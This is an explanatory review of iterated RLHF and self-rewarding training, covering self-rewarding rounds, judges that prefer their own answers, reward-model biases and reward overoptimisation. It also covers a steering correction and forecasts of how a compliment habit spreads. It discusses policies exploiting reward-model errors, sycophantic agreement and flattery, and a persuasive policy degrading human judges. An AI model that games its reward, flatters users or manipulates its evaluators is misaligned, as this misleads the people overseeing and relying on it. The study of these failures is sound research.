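In each later round, the current model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each one three times on a five-point scale. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a pair for DPO. The first batch had 3,964 pairs and the second had 6,942. In the table, round 1 is the model before any training on its own judgments.

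| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length, compared with round 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |

Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them. Like GPT-4, they found that each round increased the advantage over a baseline model. This is useful support, but the sample is small and they were evaluating their own method.

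The model's judging accuracy rose on a test that used answers written by people, which doesn't show whether it became better at judging its own answers, the skill the training depends on. This weakens what looks like the strongest argument for the method, that a better judge could write better labels for the next round. Much of the rise is also due to people, because training on the scoring examples had already raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%.

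Between rounds 1 and 3, scores fell on four of five standard knowledge and reasoning tests and stayed level on the other. The drops were small, and Yuan and colleagues attribute them to training prompts that had little to do with those tests. They leave open whether the model was partly learning to exploit its own scoring. Training also relied partly on other models. One wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 helped choose when to stop.

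*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that self-rewarding methods perform poorly in mathematics. In its method, the model judges each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. The paper also describes a version in which the model evaluates its own judgments. These changes give the model more chances to detect an error but don't add knowledge it lacks.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) includes a simplified case in which this limit is easy to calculate. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of its probability under the current policy. With β = 1 and the current policy as the reference, the best new policy squares each answer's probability and rescales the results. If a policy gives the right answer 60% of the time and one wrong answer the rest of the time, three rounds raise the right answer's share to 69%, 84% and then 96%. If the wrong answer starts at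 60%, its share grows by the same amounts, so this kind of self-reward helps only where the policy is already right more often than wrong.

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the judge changes along with the policy. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on safety questions and treated GPT-5's verdicts as correct. At first, the model's verdicts on its own answers matched GPT-5's 84.8% of the time, and three rounds of self-rewarding raised the quality of its answers from 89.9% to 92.2%.

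They then flipped a random 15% of the model's correct verdicts, which reduced agreement to 72.1%. The first update was identical whether the policy went on judging itself or the judge stayed frozen. By the third round, quality had fallen another 12.8 points when the policy judged itself, but only 0.1 points with the frozen judge. When agreement was reduced to 17%, the further losses were 48.8 points with self-judging and 6.0 points with the frozen judge.

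The flipped verdicts began as random errors, and a frozen judge largely kept them from building up. When the same weights write and judge, training on a wrong label also changes the judge, so a random error in one round can become a consistent error in the next. This is strong evidence for using a separate judge in that setting, but it doesn't establish 85% agreement as a general safety threshold, because training began to do harm at a different point for a smaller model.

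### Does a judge prefer its own answers or better answers?

A model that often picks its own answers may be right to do so. Suppose it picks them in 65% of pairs, while people who don't know which answers are the model's pick them in 58%. In log-odds, the model's preference is 0.62 and the people's is 0.32, so about half of what looks like self-preference would reflect quality as people see it. The remaining 0.30 is an estimate of bias, provided the people are good judges.

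*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) provides a firmer test by using questions with known answers, in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. It found that stronger models' preference for their own answers largely reflected better answers, but that models still tended to favour their own answers when these were wrong. This can happen even if a model doesn't recognize its own work, because a model that solved a problem incorrectly may approve the same wrong answer from anyone. A developer can check for this by showing the judge another model's answers with the same errors. If the judge approves these as often as its own, hiding the author or changing the style won't help, but using a judge with different knowledge might.

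*Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that model judges also favour models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model, such as one from the same family. A developer who uses one model both to write example answers and to judge the policy trained on them therefore risks rewarding imitation. If the same model also does the final evaluation, the imitation could look like progress.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, cite work by Malik and co-workers in which reward models also ranked answers from their own base model's lineage slightly higher. In the same work, RLHF performed better when the policy and the reward model shared a base model, which gives developers a practical reason to use related models. Fein and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to style might partly explain this benefit.

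They tested five reward models for that sensitivity. For each answer, they calculated how likely a particular language model was to produce the text, compared with other language models, then checked whether this relative likelihood predicted the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some language models. These larger correlations correspond to 4% to 16% of the variation in reward rankings. The results show that rewards depend on how typical an answer is of certain models. They don't show how much of that dependence is unjustified, because answers typical of a better model may be better.

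Self-preference can grow even without training. In *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), models repeatedly criticized and revised their own outputs. The revisions became more fluent, but the models increasingly overestimated their quality. Accurate outside feedback reduced this bias. The rewriting stage of Constitutional AI may carry the same risk if nobody else checks the rewrites.

### Biases that remain in reward models

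Fein and colleagues found several other biases in the same five reward models, four of which were at or near the top of a standard leaderboard:

- **Length:** An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones had the opposite problem and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.
- **Confidence:** Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a note of doubt.
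- **Agreement:** On questions they could otherwise answer correctly, the models agreed with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time.
- **Position:** Accuracy varied by 2% to 28% depending on where the correct choice appeared in a list.

Developers had curated the newer models' training data to remove the bias toward long answers, but some overcorrected and reversed it. Selecting against one visible habit can create the opposite habit, which a test for the original might miss.

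They corrected some of these biases without retraining. To correct the confidence bias, they averaged the reward model's internal states separately over answers with and without the hedging phrase, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then removed the component along this direction from each new answer's internal state before scoring it. This method substantially reduced the confidence bias. It also reduced the length bias and, in three of the models, the position bias. Applying all three corrections together lowered average accuracy on a general test only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

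The method failed to correct the reward models' bias toward agreeing with users. It made them less likely to endorse users' mistakes, but also less likely to endorse users' correct suggestions. The paper also classifies sensitivity to other models' styles as resistant to such a simple correction. Both biases are harder to remove because the features involved also carry useful information about quality.

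### Bringing in information from outside

An outside judge is the most direct remedy, but a model from another company isn't necessarily independent, because the two models may have learned from the same public text or from each other's answers. Before adding a judge, the developer should compare its errors with the current judge's on questions with known answers. If both approve the same wrong answers, the new judge adds little, even if its overall accuracy is high.

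Training on checkable tasks avoids some disputes about taste, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. The tests still have to be good, as Wen and colleagues' programming experiment showed when its reward was based on only the two simplest tests. Answers to many requests, such as personal questions, can't be checked this way.

Moonshot AI's report on its Kimi K2 model (2025) describes having the model judge its own answers to open-ended requests using written criteria, while training on verifiable tasks keeps updating this critic. Results from outside the model can therefore correct its judging as the policy changes. The weak point is that what the critic learns from verifiable tasks may not carry over to open-ended ones. Learning to recognize a faulty proof may make a model more careful in general, but it may not remove a preference for flattering advice.

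Consistency penalties use less information. CREAM, a method Zhu and colleagues describe, compares how models from different rounds rank the same answers. It trains on both the current ranking and its reverse, weighted by how closely the rounds agree. If the ranking of a pair gets a weight of 0.8 and its reverse gets 0.2, the loss is lowest at a score gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points. With a weight of 1, training would keep pushing the gap wider.

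CREAM should limit the harm from random errors that make verdicts change between rounds. It does nothing about errors shared across rounds, such as a stable preference for long answers, because those verdicts are consistent.

A developer can also reserve a stronger judge for occasional corrections. In an experiment on writing research plans, *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses Claude Haiku 4.5 as both the policy and the everyday judge. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 acts as the expert and gives written feedback to the everyday judge. Having the expert score every answer would set a high standard, but the paper considers this impractical for real training. Because Anthropic made both models, the experiment is a better test of how to use less expert feedback than of independent judging. An independent expert would have to be a person or a model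 with different training.

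## Retraining the reward model and the policy between rounds

No matter who supplies the labels, the labels describe answers that the policy wrote before its latest update. Suppose the first round's answers about dense bread run from 50 to 200 words, and the longer ones are consistently better. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher. Policy training then produces 800-word answers, and the reward model scores them higher still, although no judge has seen an answer that long and most readers would give up halfway. In another round, the judge sees some of the 800-word answers.

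*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) adds that the reward model becomes unreliable at high scores because the initial policy's answers tend to score low. A developer who repeats rounds must decide which old comparisons to keep, whether to keep using old reward models, and whether to continue training the current policy or restart from the initial one.

### How far one reward model can take a policy

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how long a policy can train against one reward model before the real quality of its answers falls. They used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT work to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model and tracked the gold model's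 score for the policy's answers.

The gold score rose at first and then fell. Under reinforcement learning it followed the curve

gold score = d × (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when d is about 4.5, drops to 0.79 at d = 10, and goes below zero soon after d = 12. The small reward model's own score keeps climbing all the while, so a developer who watches only that score gets no warning.

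Larger reward models had a smaller b, which delays and softens the fall. More comparisons also helped, though less predictably, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the size of the data set. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference.

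Gao and colleagues found that, at any given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with a KL penalty as without it, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Avoiding a separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites work by Rafailov and co-workers that found the same rise and fall when training directly on pairs, which answers a question the original DPO paper left open.

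Gao and colleagues also used their curve to predict the benefit of several rounds. They assumed that each new reward model starts a fresh curve with the same a and b, and that the distances covered in each round add up. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total is

gold score = d × (a − b log d + b log k)

so the gain from splitting the journey is b × d × log k. In the example, one round to d = 10 earns 0.79, two rounds of 5 earn 3.56, and four rounds of 2.5 earn 6.33. But the same arithmetic gives −2.5 for two rounds that each run to d = 15. Repeating rounds helps if the policy stops each time before the reward model starts to mislead it.

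The researchers didn't test this prediction, and they expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds. If a reward model's score is true quality plus random noise, choosing high-scoring answers partly means choosing answers whose noise happened to be high. This lowers *a*, and the predicted gain from extra rounds doesn't depend on *a*, so extra rounds wouldn't reduce this error.

### Weekly rounds at Anthropic

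In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic updated the reward model and the policy about once a week. Crowdworkers talked with each new policy and compared its answers. The comparisons came in three batches. The first used the initial models, the second used the best of several samples as ranked by early reward models, and the third used policies from the weekly rounds.

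The weekly batch contained more high-quality answers, which earlier data had lacked, though the evidence for this comes from Anthropic's own reward models. Crowdworkers preferred the weekly models to models trained on the fixed data. Differences in the amount of data could have explained this, so Bai and colleagues also compared models with the data size and training settings held fixed. They report that the result supports the same conclusion.

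They also had a way to detect overoptimisation without a gold reward model. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, trained a policy against one and scored the policy's answers with the other. The two reward models agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other. The method reveals errors found in only one half of the data, but a mistake the judges made throughout would appear in both halves and go unnoticed.

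Fresh answers don't always cover the range that training needs. In conversations designed to provoke harm, crowdworkers picked the more harmful answer at each step, so the conversations got steadily worse. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this helped explore bad behaviour but was probably a poor way to teach good behaviour.

### A controlled test of four rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the choices a developer faces between rounds. The policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, first trained on example answers. In each round it wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model picked the better one. A new reward model with 70 million or 160 million parameters learned from these comparisons, starting from the same base model every round. The policy then trained against the new reward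 model with PPO for 6,000 steps.

The researchers ran four rounds and used eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which had four. During policy training, they measured the gold score every 300 steps on 2,000 prompts that neither model had trained on. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 reduced the reward by 0.02 points. The penalty could do little to constrain the policy, which makes the test more useful for studying the other choices.

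#### Which comparisons to keep

Wolf and colleagues tried three ways to build each round's training set: the latest 1,000 comparisons, 1,000 comparisons drawn equally from all rounds, or every comparison so far. In this test, they reset the policy to the supervised model before each round and trained it only against the newest reward model.

By the fourth round, all three methods did much better than the first round had. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but this did not happen with any of the methods in the fourth. Keeping all the comparisons worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. The mixed sample did slightly better than the latest comparisons alone.

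These results separate the benefit of fresh answers from the benefit of more comparisons. The latest 1,000 comparisons gave better results than the first 1,000, so fresh answers help even when the quantity stays the same. The mixed sample and the full collection both covered all rounds, but by round four the full collection was four times larger, so much of its advantage probably came from size. Gao and colleagues' threshold of about 2,000 comparisons also suggests this, although their models were different. A run with 4,000 comparisons from the initial policy would have shown how much of the total improvement a developer could get by buying more labels at the start.

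The argument against keeping all the data is that retraining takes more compute. If each round adds one batch, a developer who retrains on everything processes ten batches over four rounds, compared with four for a developer who uses only the latest batch. Over 14 rounds, the totals are 105 and 14. The extra compute is rarely a good reason to discard human comparisons, because training a reward model on an old label costs far less than buying a new one.

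#### Whether to combine reward models

Old reward models can also carry information into later rounds. Wolf and colleagues compared the newest reward model with three combinations of all the reward models so far: the average of their scores, the lowest of their scores, and a single model made by averaging their parameters.

Suppose four successive reward models score a flattering answer at 1.2, 0.9, 1.0 and −0.5, because judges rejected flattery only in the last round. The average is 0.65, since the three older models outweigh the newest one. Using the lowest score instead gives −0.5. This also helps when the newest model no longer penalizes a fault that earlier models did, but a good answer then gets a low score if any one model underrates it.

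With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or the parameters worked about as well as using the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, using either the average or the lowest score did much better, and by the fourth round came close to the results of keeping all the data. Running several reward models during policy training takes more memory and computation than averaging their parameters, which leaves only one model to run. If a developer still has the old comparisons, training one reward model on all of them is simpler, and it worked at both sizes.

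#### Where to restart the policy

The policy's starting point in each round had the largest effect on whether training succeeded. Restarting from the supervised model before every round was the most reliable option. The worst was continuing from the last policy with the mixed sample of comparisons. That policy overoptimised in the first two rounds, and its average gold score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth. With the same sampling method but a restart each time, the gold score improved every round.

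Continued training had also made the policy's answers less varied. If a policy almost always writes one kind of answer, a better reward model has few alternatives to reward. The policy also produces fewer pairs that could be used to find what is wrong, as in the 2q(1 − q) example for human comparisons.

A compromise is to start partway between the old starting point and the newly trained policy:

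new start = (1 − η) × old start + η × trained policy

The formula applies to every parameter, so with η = 0.5 each round starts halfway between the previous round's initial and final values. This method improved steadily but remained behind full restarts, and it couldn't recover the runs that had overoptimised most. It did better with the larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that it might match full restarts over more rounds.

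Continued training failed, which appears to contradict Gao and colleagues' prediction, since they assumed a policy that picks up where it left off. But Gao and colleagues divided a fixed distance into shorter stretches, whereas Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in every round, far enough to overoptimise. Their policies were closer to the example with two rounds to d = 15. Stopping each round at its peak might make continued training much safer, and Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for any policy that doesn't restart.

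A policy that is restarted each round has to relearn good behavior every time, and it can't build on more than one round of training. A fixed starting point and a fixed reference model also limit how far corrections can move it, as the apology example showed. The comparisons still accumulate, however, so a restarted policy benefits from earlier rounds through its reward model.

#### What four rounds didn't fix

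Under the best configuration, the gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed with each round, but most methods improved little after the third. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every configuration.

Average scores also showed only part of the problem. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of scores from the two reward models, after rescaling each to the same average and variance. In every round, the distributions became more similar as the policy began to produce answers like those in the latest training data, then diverged again as it moved beyond them. A developer should therefore expect each new reward model to become unreliable at some point, even if that happens later than it did with the previous one.

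### The effect that ordinary training ignores

Wolf and colleagues describe the ideal end point of repeated rounds as a reward model that would stay the same if the developer trained a policy against it, collected that policy's answers and retrained the reward model on them. Mathematicians call such a model performatively stable. The standard theorem guarantees steady progress towards it only under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model causes a small change in the answers.

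Policy training often breaks that condition. In the two-answer example from the first round, the reference model gives answer A 30% of the time. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, moving A's score from 0.1 below B's to 0.1 above it raises the best policy's share of A from about 5% to 76%. Stability wouldn't guarantee quality either, because a reward model can score all of the policy's current answers correctly and still be wrong about better answers that the policy never writes.

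In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that ordinary training tends towards a bad end point because it ignores how the policy affects the next reward model. They treat the rounds as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and another responds. The policy moves first by writing answers, and the reward model responds by fitting the labels on those answers.

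Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and φ for the reward model's. After retraining, the best φ depends on which answers the policy wrote, so write it as φ*(θ). If J is the usual training objective, expected reward minus the KL penalty, then what the policy will actually receive is

F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ))

The policy's parameters appear twice in this expression, so the chain rule gives two terms:

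dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ*/dθ)

The term ∂J/∂θ is the effect of changing the answers while the reward model stays fixed. Methods such as PPO use only this term. Gauthier and colleagues call the rest parameter steering. Different answers produce different training data, which change the reward model and therefore the scores it gives.

To calculate the steering term, they ask how the reward model would change if one answer became slightly more common in its training data. Statisticians call this the answer's influence:

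influence = −H⁻¹ × ∇ℓ

Here ∇ℓ is the direction of parameter change that most increases the reward model's error on that answer. The minus sign reverses it because training reduces the error. H measures how steeply the total error rises as the parameters move away from their best values, so the steeper the rise, the less one more example moves them.

Now let g be the average direction in which changing the reward model's parameters raises the scores of the policy's answers. For a prompt x and an answer y, the derivation ends with

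effective reward(x, y) = r(x, y) + g · influence(x, y)

An answer's effective reward is its current score, r, plus the change in the policy's average score that would result from training the next reward model on slightly more answers like it. Ordinary training uses only r. Gauthier and colleagues' method, foresighted policy optimization, adds the second term.

#### A correction that a computer can calculate

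Calculating H⁻¹ for a large model is impractical, so they simplify. They ignore H, replace the average direction g with the direction that raises this particular answer's score, and use the reward model's current parameters. If the reward model learns to match ratings U by minimizing half the squared error, the corrected reward becomes

corrected reward = r − γ × (r − U) × ‖∇r‖²

The bracket is how much the reward model overrates the answer. The last factor, ‖∇r‖², measures how easily retraining can change the answer's score, and γ sets the strength of the correction. If γ = 0.1 and ‖∇r‖² = 4, an answer with a score of 3 and a true rating of 1 gets a corrected score of 3 − 0.1 × 2 × 4 = 2.2. Another answer, with a score of 2.5 and a true rating of 2.6, gets 2.54 and now ranks above the first.

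The exact version, which Gauthier and colleagues describe as self-correcting, doesn't always lower the reward of an overrated answer. For example, a reward model might have a single weight, for politeness, which is currently 1. Nine in ten of the policy's answers are polite and score 1, while the rest are rude and score −1. The true ratings are 0.89 for polite answers and −2 for rude ones, so the reward model overrates rude answers by a point. Training on more rude answers would increase the weight, which would raise the score of every polite answer. The exact formula therefore adds 0.8 to a rude answer's reward, while the simplified formula, with γ = 1, subtracts 1.

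In this example the rude answer still ranks below the polite one. But the exact objective can reward a policy for raising the scores its future reward model gives, which is a worrying incentive to add to training. The simplified correction always penalizes overrating, so it may be safer than the formula it approximates. All the training experiments used simplified versions.

The simplified correction still needs the true rating U for every answer under consideration, and a developer who had those ratings could train on them directly. Gauthier and colleagues therefore propose a "lookahead" version, which replaces the correction with the change in the answer's score between two successive reward models. If retraining has lowered the score, the older model probably overrated the answer, and the lookahead version relies on the newer model still overrating it.

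For pairwise comparisons, the overestimate is the reward model's overconfidence about which answer judges will prefer. If the model gives an answer an 80% chance of winning and judges would choose it 60% of the time, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The lookahead version estimates this overconfidence from the latest change in the gap between the two answers' scores.

### How well the correction worked

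In the main toy experiment, an "answer" is a list of ten numbers. Its true quality peaks at 10 at one point and falls in every direction from there. The reward model is a small neural network with two layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy took 15 training steps and contributed five new answers, and the reward model trained on the latest 50 answers.

Ordinary training first moved the policy towards the best point, then away from it as the policy exploited the reward model's errors. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment collapse. With the simplified correction, which used the true ratings, the policy settled close to the best point. Repeating the experiment with five random seeds gave similar results. In an even simpler version with 50 numbers, of which only three affected true quality, ordinary training increasingly exploited the other 47.

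The derivation assumes that the reward model's error has a single lowest point and curves upwards in every direction. That assumption failed at all 81 checkpoints where the researchers tested it in the ten-number experiment. Ignoring H still changed the direction of the correction very little there, which is reassuring about that simplification. The result is less informative about replacing the average direction g, because the toy policy's answers all lie close together and a language model's answers to varied prompts don't.

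The language-model experiment began with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt and trained on the highest-scoring one, with or without a correction. A frozen copy of the original Llama model judged answers during training and also wrote the comparison answer. After training, Qwen3.5-9B compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

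| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with the judge's ratings, against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction, against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Correction with the judge's ratings, against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63.2% result comes from comparing methods with unequal information. The corrected policy used the judge's ratings of all eight candidates before choosing one, while the ordinarily trained policy learned about the judge only through the reward model. The experiment doesn't include the obvious baseline of choosing the candidate with the best rating.

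The training judge makes the result even harder to interpret. It rated each answer as 5 minus the average surprise per token, so it favoured text the starting model was likely to write. The correction may therefore have worked partly by keeping the policy close to the starting model. None of the comparisons includes the untrained starting model, so we can't tell whether any of the policies improved on it.

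Some wins may also reflect caution, because the researchers told Qwen to punish confident false statements. In examples they selected, the policy with access to the ratings declined to say whether vaccines alter DNA and failed to name the United Arab Emirates. The ordinarily trained policy answered both questions correctly. All three policies still scored about 49% on a general knowledge test, so the correction didn't cause a broad loss of ability.

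The lookahead result is the fairer test, but it is weak evidence. Nearly half the comparisons were ties, and the training runs used a single random seed. The one-sided p-value is 0.029, so a two-sided test would give about 0.057. The estimate worked fairly well, matching the direction of the reward model's true error for 93% of candidates. The method is therefore worth testing at a larger scale, but developers have little reason yet to prefer it to remedies that take fewer resources.

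### Why error shrank in one study and grew in the other

Wolf and colleagues found that reward models improved over repeated rounds, while Gauthier and colleagues found that repeated rounds could drive a policy away from good answers. These findings conflict much less when the individual configurations are compared side by side. The toy rows below all use ordinary training, without the correction.

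| Experiment | Data for the next reward model | Where the policy starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, four rounds | All comparisons | Supervised model | Best results, with a narrowing error |
| Language model, four rounds | 1,000 comparisons from all rounds | Supervised model | Improvement every round |
| Language model, four rounds | 1,000 comparisons from all rounds | Last policy | Average gold score no higher than zero in rounds 3 and 4 |
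| Toy, small reward model | Latest 50 answers | Last policy | Collapse |
| Toy, small reward model | All answers | Last policy | Policy approaches the best point |
| Toy, large reward model | Latest 50 answers | Last policy | Collapse mostly disappears |

Retaining old data explains part of the difference. When the toy reward model was trained on only the latest 50 answers, it could lose what it had learned about the kinds of answers the policy no longer gave. Increasing the number to 500 didn't reliably help, but keeping the full history did. A developer who keeps only the last few rounds of data may get less protection than expected.

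The reward model also needs enough capacity to represent the judge's preferences over the answers the policy is likely to reach. A network with two layers of 32 units represented the sharp peak in true quality poorly, so fixing an error in one place could create another elsewhere. Layers of 256 units mostly solved this. Wolf and colleagues' reward models still improved despite being 44 to 100 times smaller than the gold model, so the ratio of sizes is a poor guide to whether a reward model has enough capacity.

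Restarts probably explain the rest, though this is an inference that Gauthier and colleagues didn't test. A policy that restarts from the supervised model can't carry an exploit directly into the next round. It has to relearn the exploit against a reward model now trained on judges' rejections of it. Without restarts, the policy has already changed by the time the reward model is trained to penalize an exploit, and may be exploiting a new error.

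The language-model experiment shares the conditions that made collapse likely in the toy settings. The policy never restarted, the reward model learned from new pairs without revisiting old ones, and only the reward model's final layer could change. But Gauthier and colleagues report no decline in quality over the 500 rounds, so they have demonstrated collapse only in the toy settings.

A developer can start with the easier remedies, which are keeping all the comparisons, retraining a sufficiently large reward model on them, stopping policy training early, and restarting it from the supervised model. The steering correction is most relevant when one of these is impossible, such as when a deployed model has to keep learning without restarts.

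### If the judge changes too

In all of these studies, the policy can't affect the judge's mistakes. Gao and colleagues say that their results leave out any gap between the labels and what people really want. Wolf and colleagues' gold reward model applies the same standard in every round, and Gauthier and colleagues' derivation treats the true ratings as fixed. But a persuasive policy can make human judges worse at spotting errors, as happened with Wen and colleagues' timed evaluators. A shrinking gap between the reward model and the judge may then only mean that the reward model is learning the judge's new mistakes.

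The steering correction could speed this up. Suppose the reward model gives a misleading answer a score of 1, the judge has come to rate it 2, and its real value is 0. Because the correction uses the judge's rating, which is higher than the reward model's score, it raises the answer's reward.

The advice to keep every comparison is also harder to apply when the judges' standards change. Suppose judges preferred answers with an apology in 60% of 3,000 older pairs, and new instructions cut that to 30% in the latest 1,000. Across all 4,000 pairs, judges still preferred the apology 52.5% of the time, so the reward model continues to reward it. Here the developer should relabel the old pairs or give them less weight. But if the judges' standards have slipped because they have grown used to the model's answers, the old labels are better, and discarding them would remove the best evidence against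 the new habit.

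## Estimating whether a bias grows or fades over many rounds

Even if judges' preference is too slight to change the model much in any one round of training, ten rounds may turn an occasional habit into the usual one. Suppose 10% of a policy's answers open by complimenting the user's question, and judges pick the answer with the compliment in 62% of the pairs where only one answer has it. A developer can use these two numbers to estimate how common the habit will become over further rounds.

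*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop simple enough for this calculation. In each round, a model writes K answers to a prompt, a judge picks one, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. The paper is mainly about image generators such as Midjourney, which offers users four images per prompt. A public data set, JourneyDB, collects the images users chose to enlarge. The same mathematics describes a language model trained only to imitate winning answers, without a reward model or the losing answers.

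### How the picks change the next model

The judge picks each answer with a probability proportional to exp(reward), which for two answers is the Bradley–Terry model. If the next model copies the picks exactly, then for an answer x with reward r(x),

new probability = old probability × average of [K exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + S)]

S is the sum of exp(reward) over the other K − 1 answers, and the average covers all the answers the model might write alongside x. The factor K appears because x could be any of the K answers. The multiplier is always below K, so with two candidates no answer can more than double its probability in one round.

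When K is large, S comes close to K times the average of exp(reward) across the model's answers. The K's then cancel:

new probability = old probability × exp(r(x)) / average of exp(reward)

This is the RLHF optimum with β = 1 and the previous policy as the reference model. The needless apologies that grew from 50% to 88% of answers in five rounds followed the same rule.

The multipliers compound, so t rounds multiply each original probability by exp(t × reward) before rescaling. Ferbach and colleagues point out that a single RLHF run with β = 1/t has the same optimum. Ten rounds of imitation therefore change a model as much as one RLHF run at β = 0.1, provided that run reaches its optimum. With a low β, a habit should spread in far fewer rounds of RLHF than of imitation.

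The large-K rule also explains why the average reward rises. Under the new model, the average of exp(reward) is the old average of its square divided by the old average. Since variance is the average square minus the squared average,

new average = old average + variance / old average

For any K of at least two, the paper proves that each round raises the average of exp(reward) by at least (K − 1)/K times the variance of exp(reward), divided by its highest value. The average can't exceed that highest value, so the total gain over all rounds is finite and the variance must shrink towards zero.

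In the long run, the model gives only the highest-reward answers that the initial model could give. Those answers keep their initial proportions relative to each other, so they still vary in ways that don't affect the judge's preferences.

### Ten rounds of one habit

The following figures are arithmetic based on this model. Suppose a compliment raises an answer's reward by 0.5, which corresponds to the 62% win rate, and the answers are otherwise equal. If a share q of answers contains a compliment, 2q(1 − q) of pairs differ on it, as before, and q² of pairs have it in both answers. With K = 2, the share among the picks is

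new q = q² + 2q(1 − q) × 0.6225 = q + 0.245 × q(1 − q)

In the large-K limit, each round multiplies the odds of a compliment by exp(0.5), or about 1.65. The odds start at 1 to 9, and ten rounds multiply them by 148, which gives odds of 16.5 to 1.

If half of each round's training data is reference data in which 10% of answers contain a compliment, the rule for K = 2 becomes

new q = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × [q + 0.245 × q(1 − q)]

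| Rounds completed | K = 2 | Large K | K = 2, half reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 15.5% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 26% | 58% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 53% | 94% | 12.7% |
| 20 | 94% | Nearly 100% | 12.7% |

With two candidates and no reference data, the habit of giving compliments gains about two percentage points in the first round and about six in the tenth. Growth speeds up because more pairs contain one answer with a compliment and one without, and it will slow down as compliments become nearly universal. A developer will underestimate the danger if they judge it by the first round's change.

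Long forecasts also magnify errors in the measured win rate. Among 10,000 pairs from the initial policy, about 1,800 would contain exactly one compliment, so the 95% confidence interval for the 0.5 edge would be roughly 0.4 to 0.6. The forecast for round ten then ranges from 42% to 64%, even if everything else in the model is right.

The developer should forecast the next round from the raw win rate in those mixed pairs, without adjusting for other differences between the answers. If complimentary answers also tend to be more accurate, their accuracy helps the compliments spread too.

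### How much reference data is enough

With K = 2, compliments settle at 62% of answers when reference data make up 10% of each round, at 31% when they make up 20%, and at 12.7% when they make up 50%. The change is steep because selection multiplies a rare trait's share by about 1.245 each round, while replacing a fifth of the training data multiplies the selected part by 0.8, which gives a product just under one. With less reference data, selection can spread a rare trait faster than the reference data dilute it.

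The break-even share of reference data rises with the number of candidates. At the same reward edge, it is about 20% with two candidates and 30% with four, and it approaches 39% as the number of candidates grows. The content of the reference data also matters. If half the data come from a source with no compliments, the habit falls below 0.1% within ten rounds, even though the judges prefer it.

Ferbach and colleagues prove a general limit on how far such a process can move from its reference data. If λ, the ratio of selected to reference data, is below 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence never exceeds −log(1 − λ(K − 1)). With K = 2, selected data must make up less than half of the total, so the half-and-half example falls just outside the theorem, although it still settles. The limit is very loose. If a third of the data are selected, the theorem allows a divergence of 0.69, while the compliment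 example reaches only about 0.0008.

Their companion result shows that the average of exp(reward) stays above its level in the reference data whenever rewards vary. Reference data therefore limit a bias that judges favor, but don't eliminate it.

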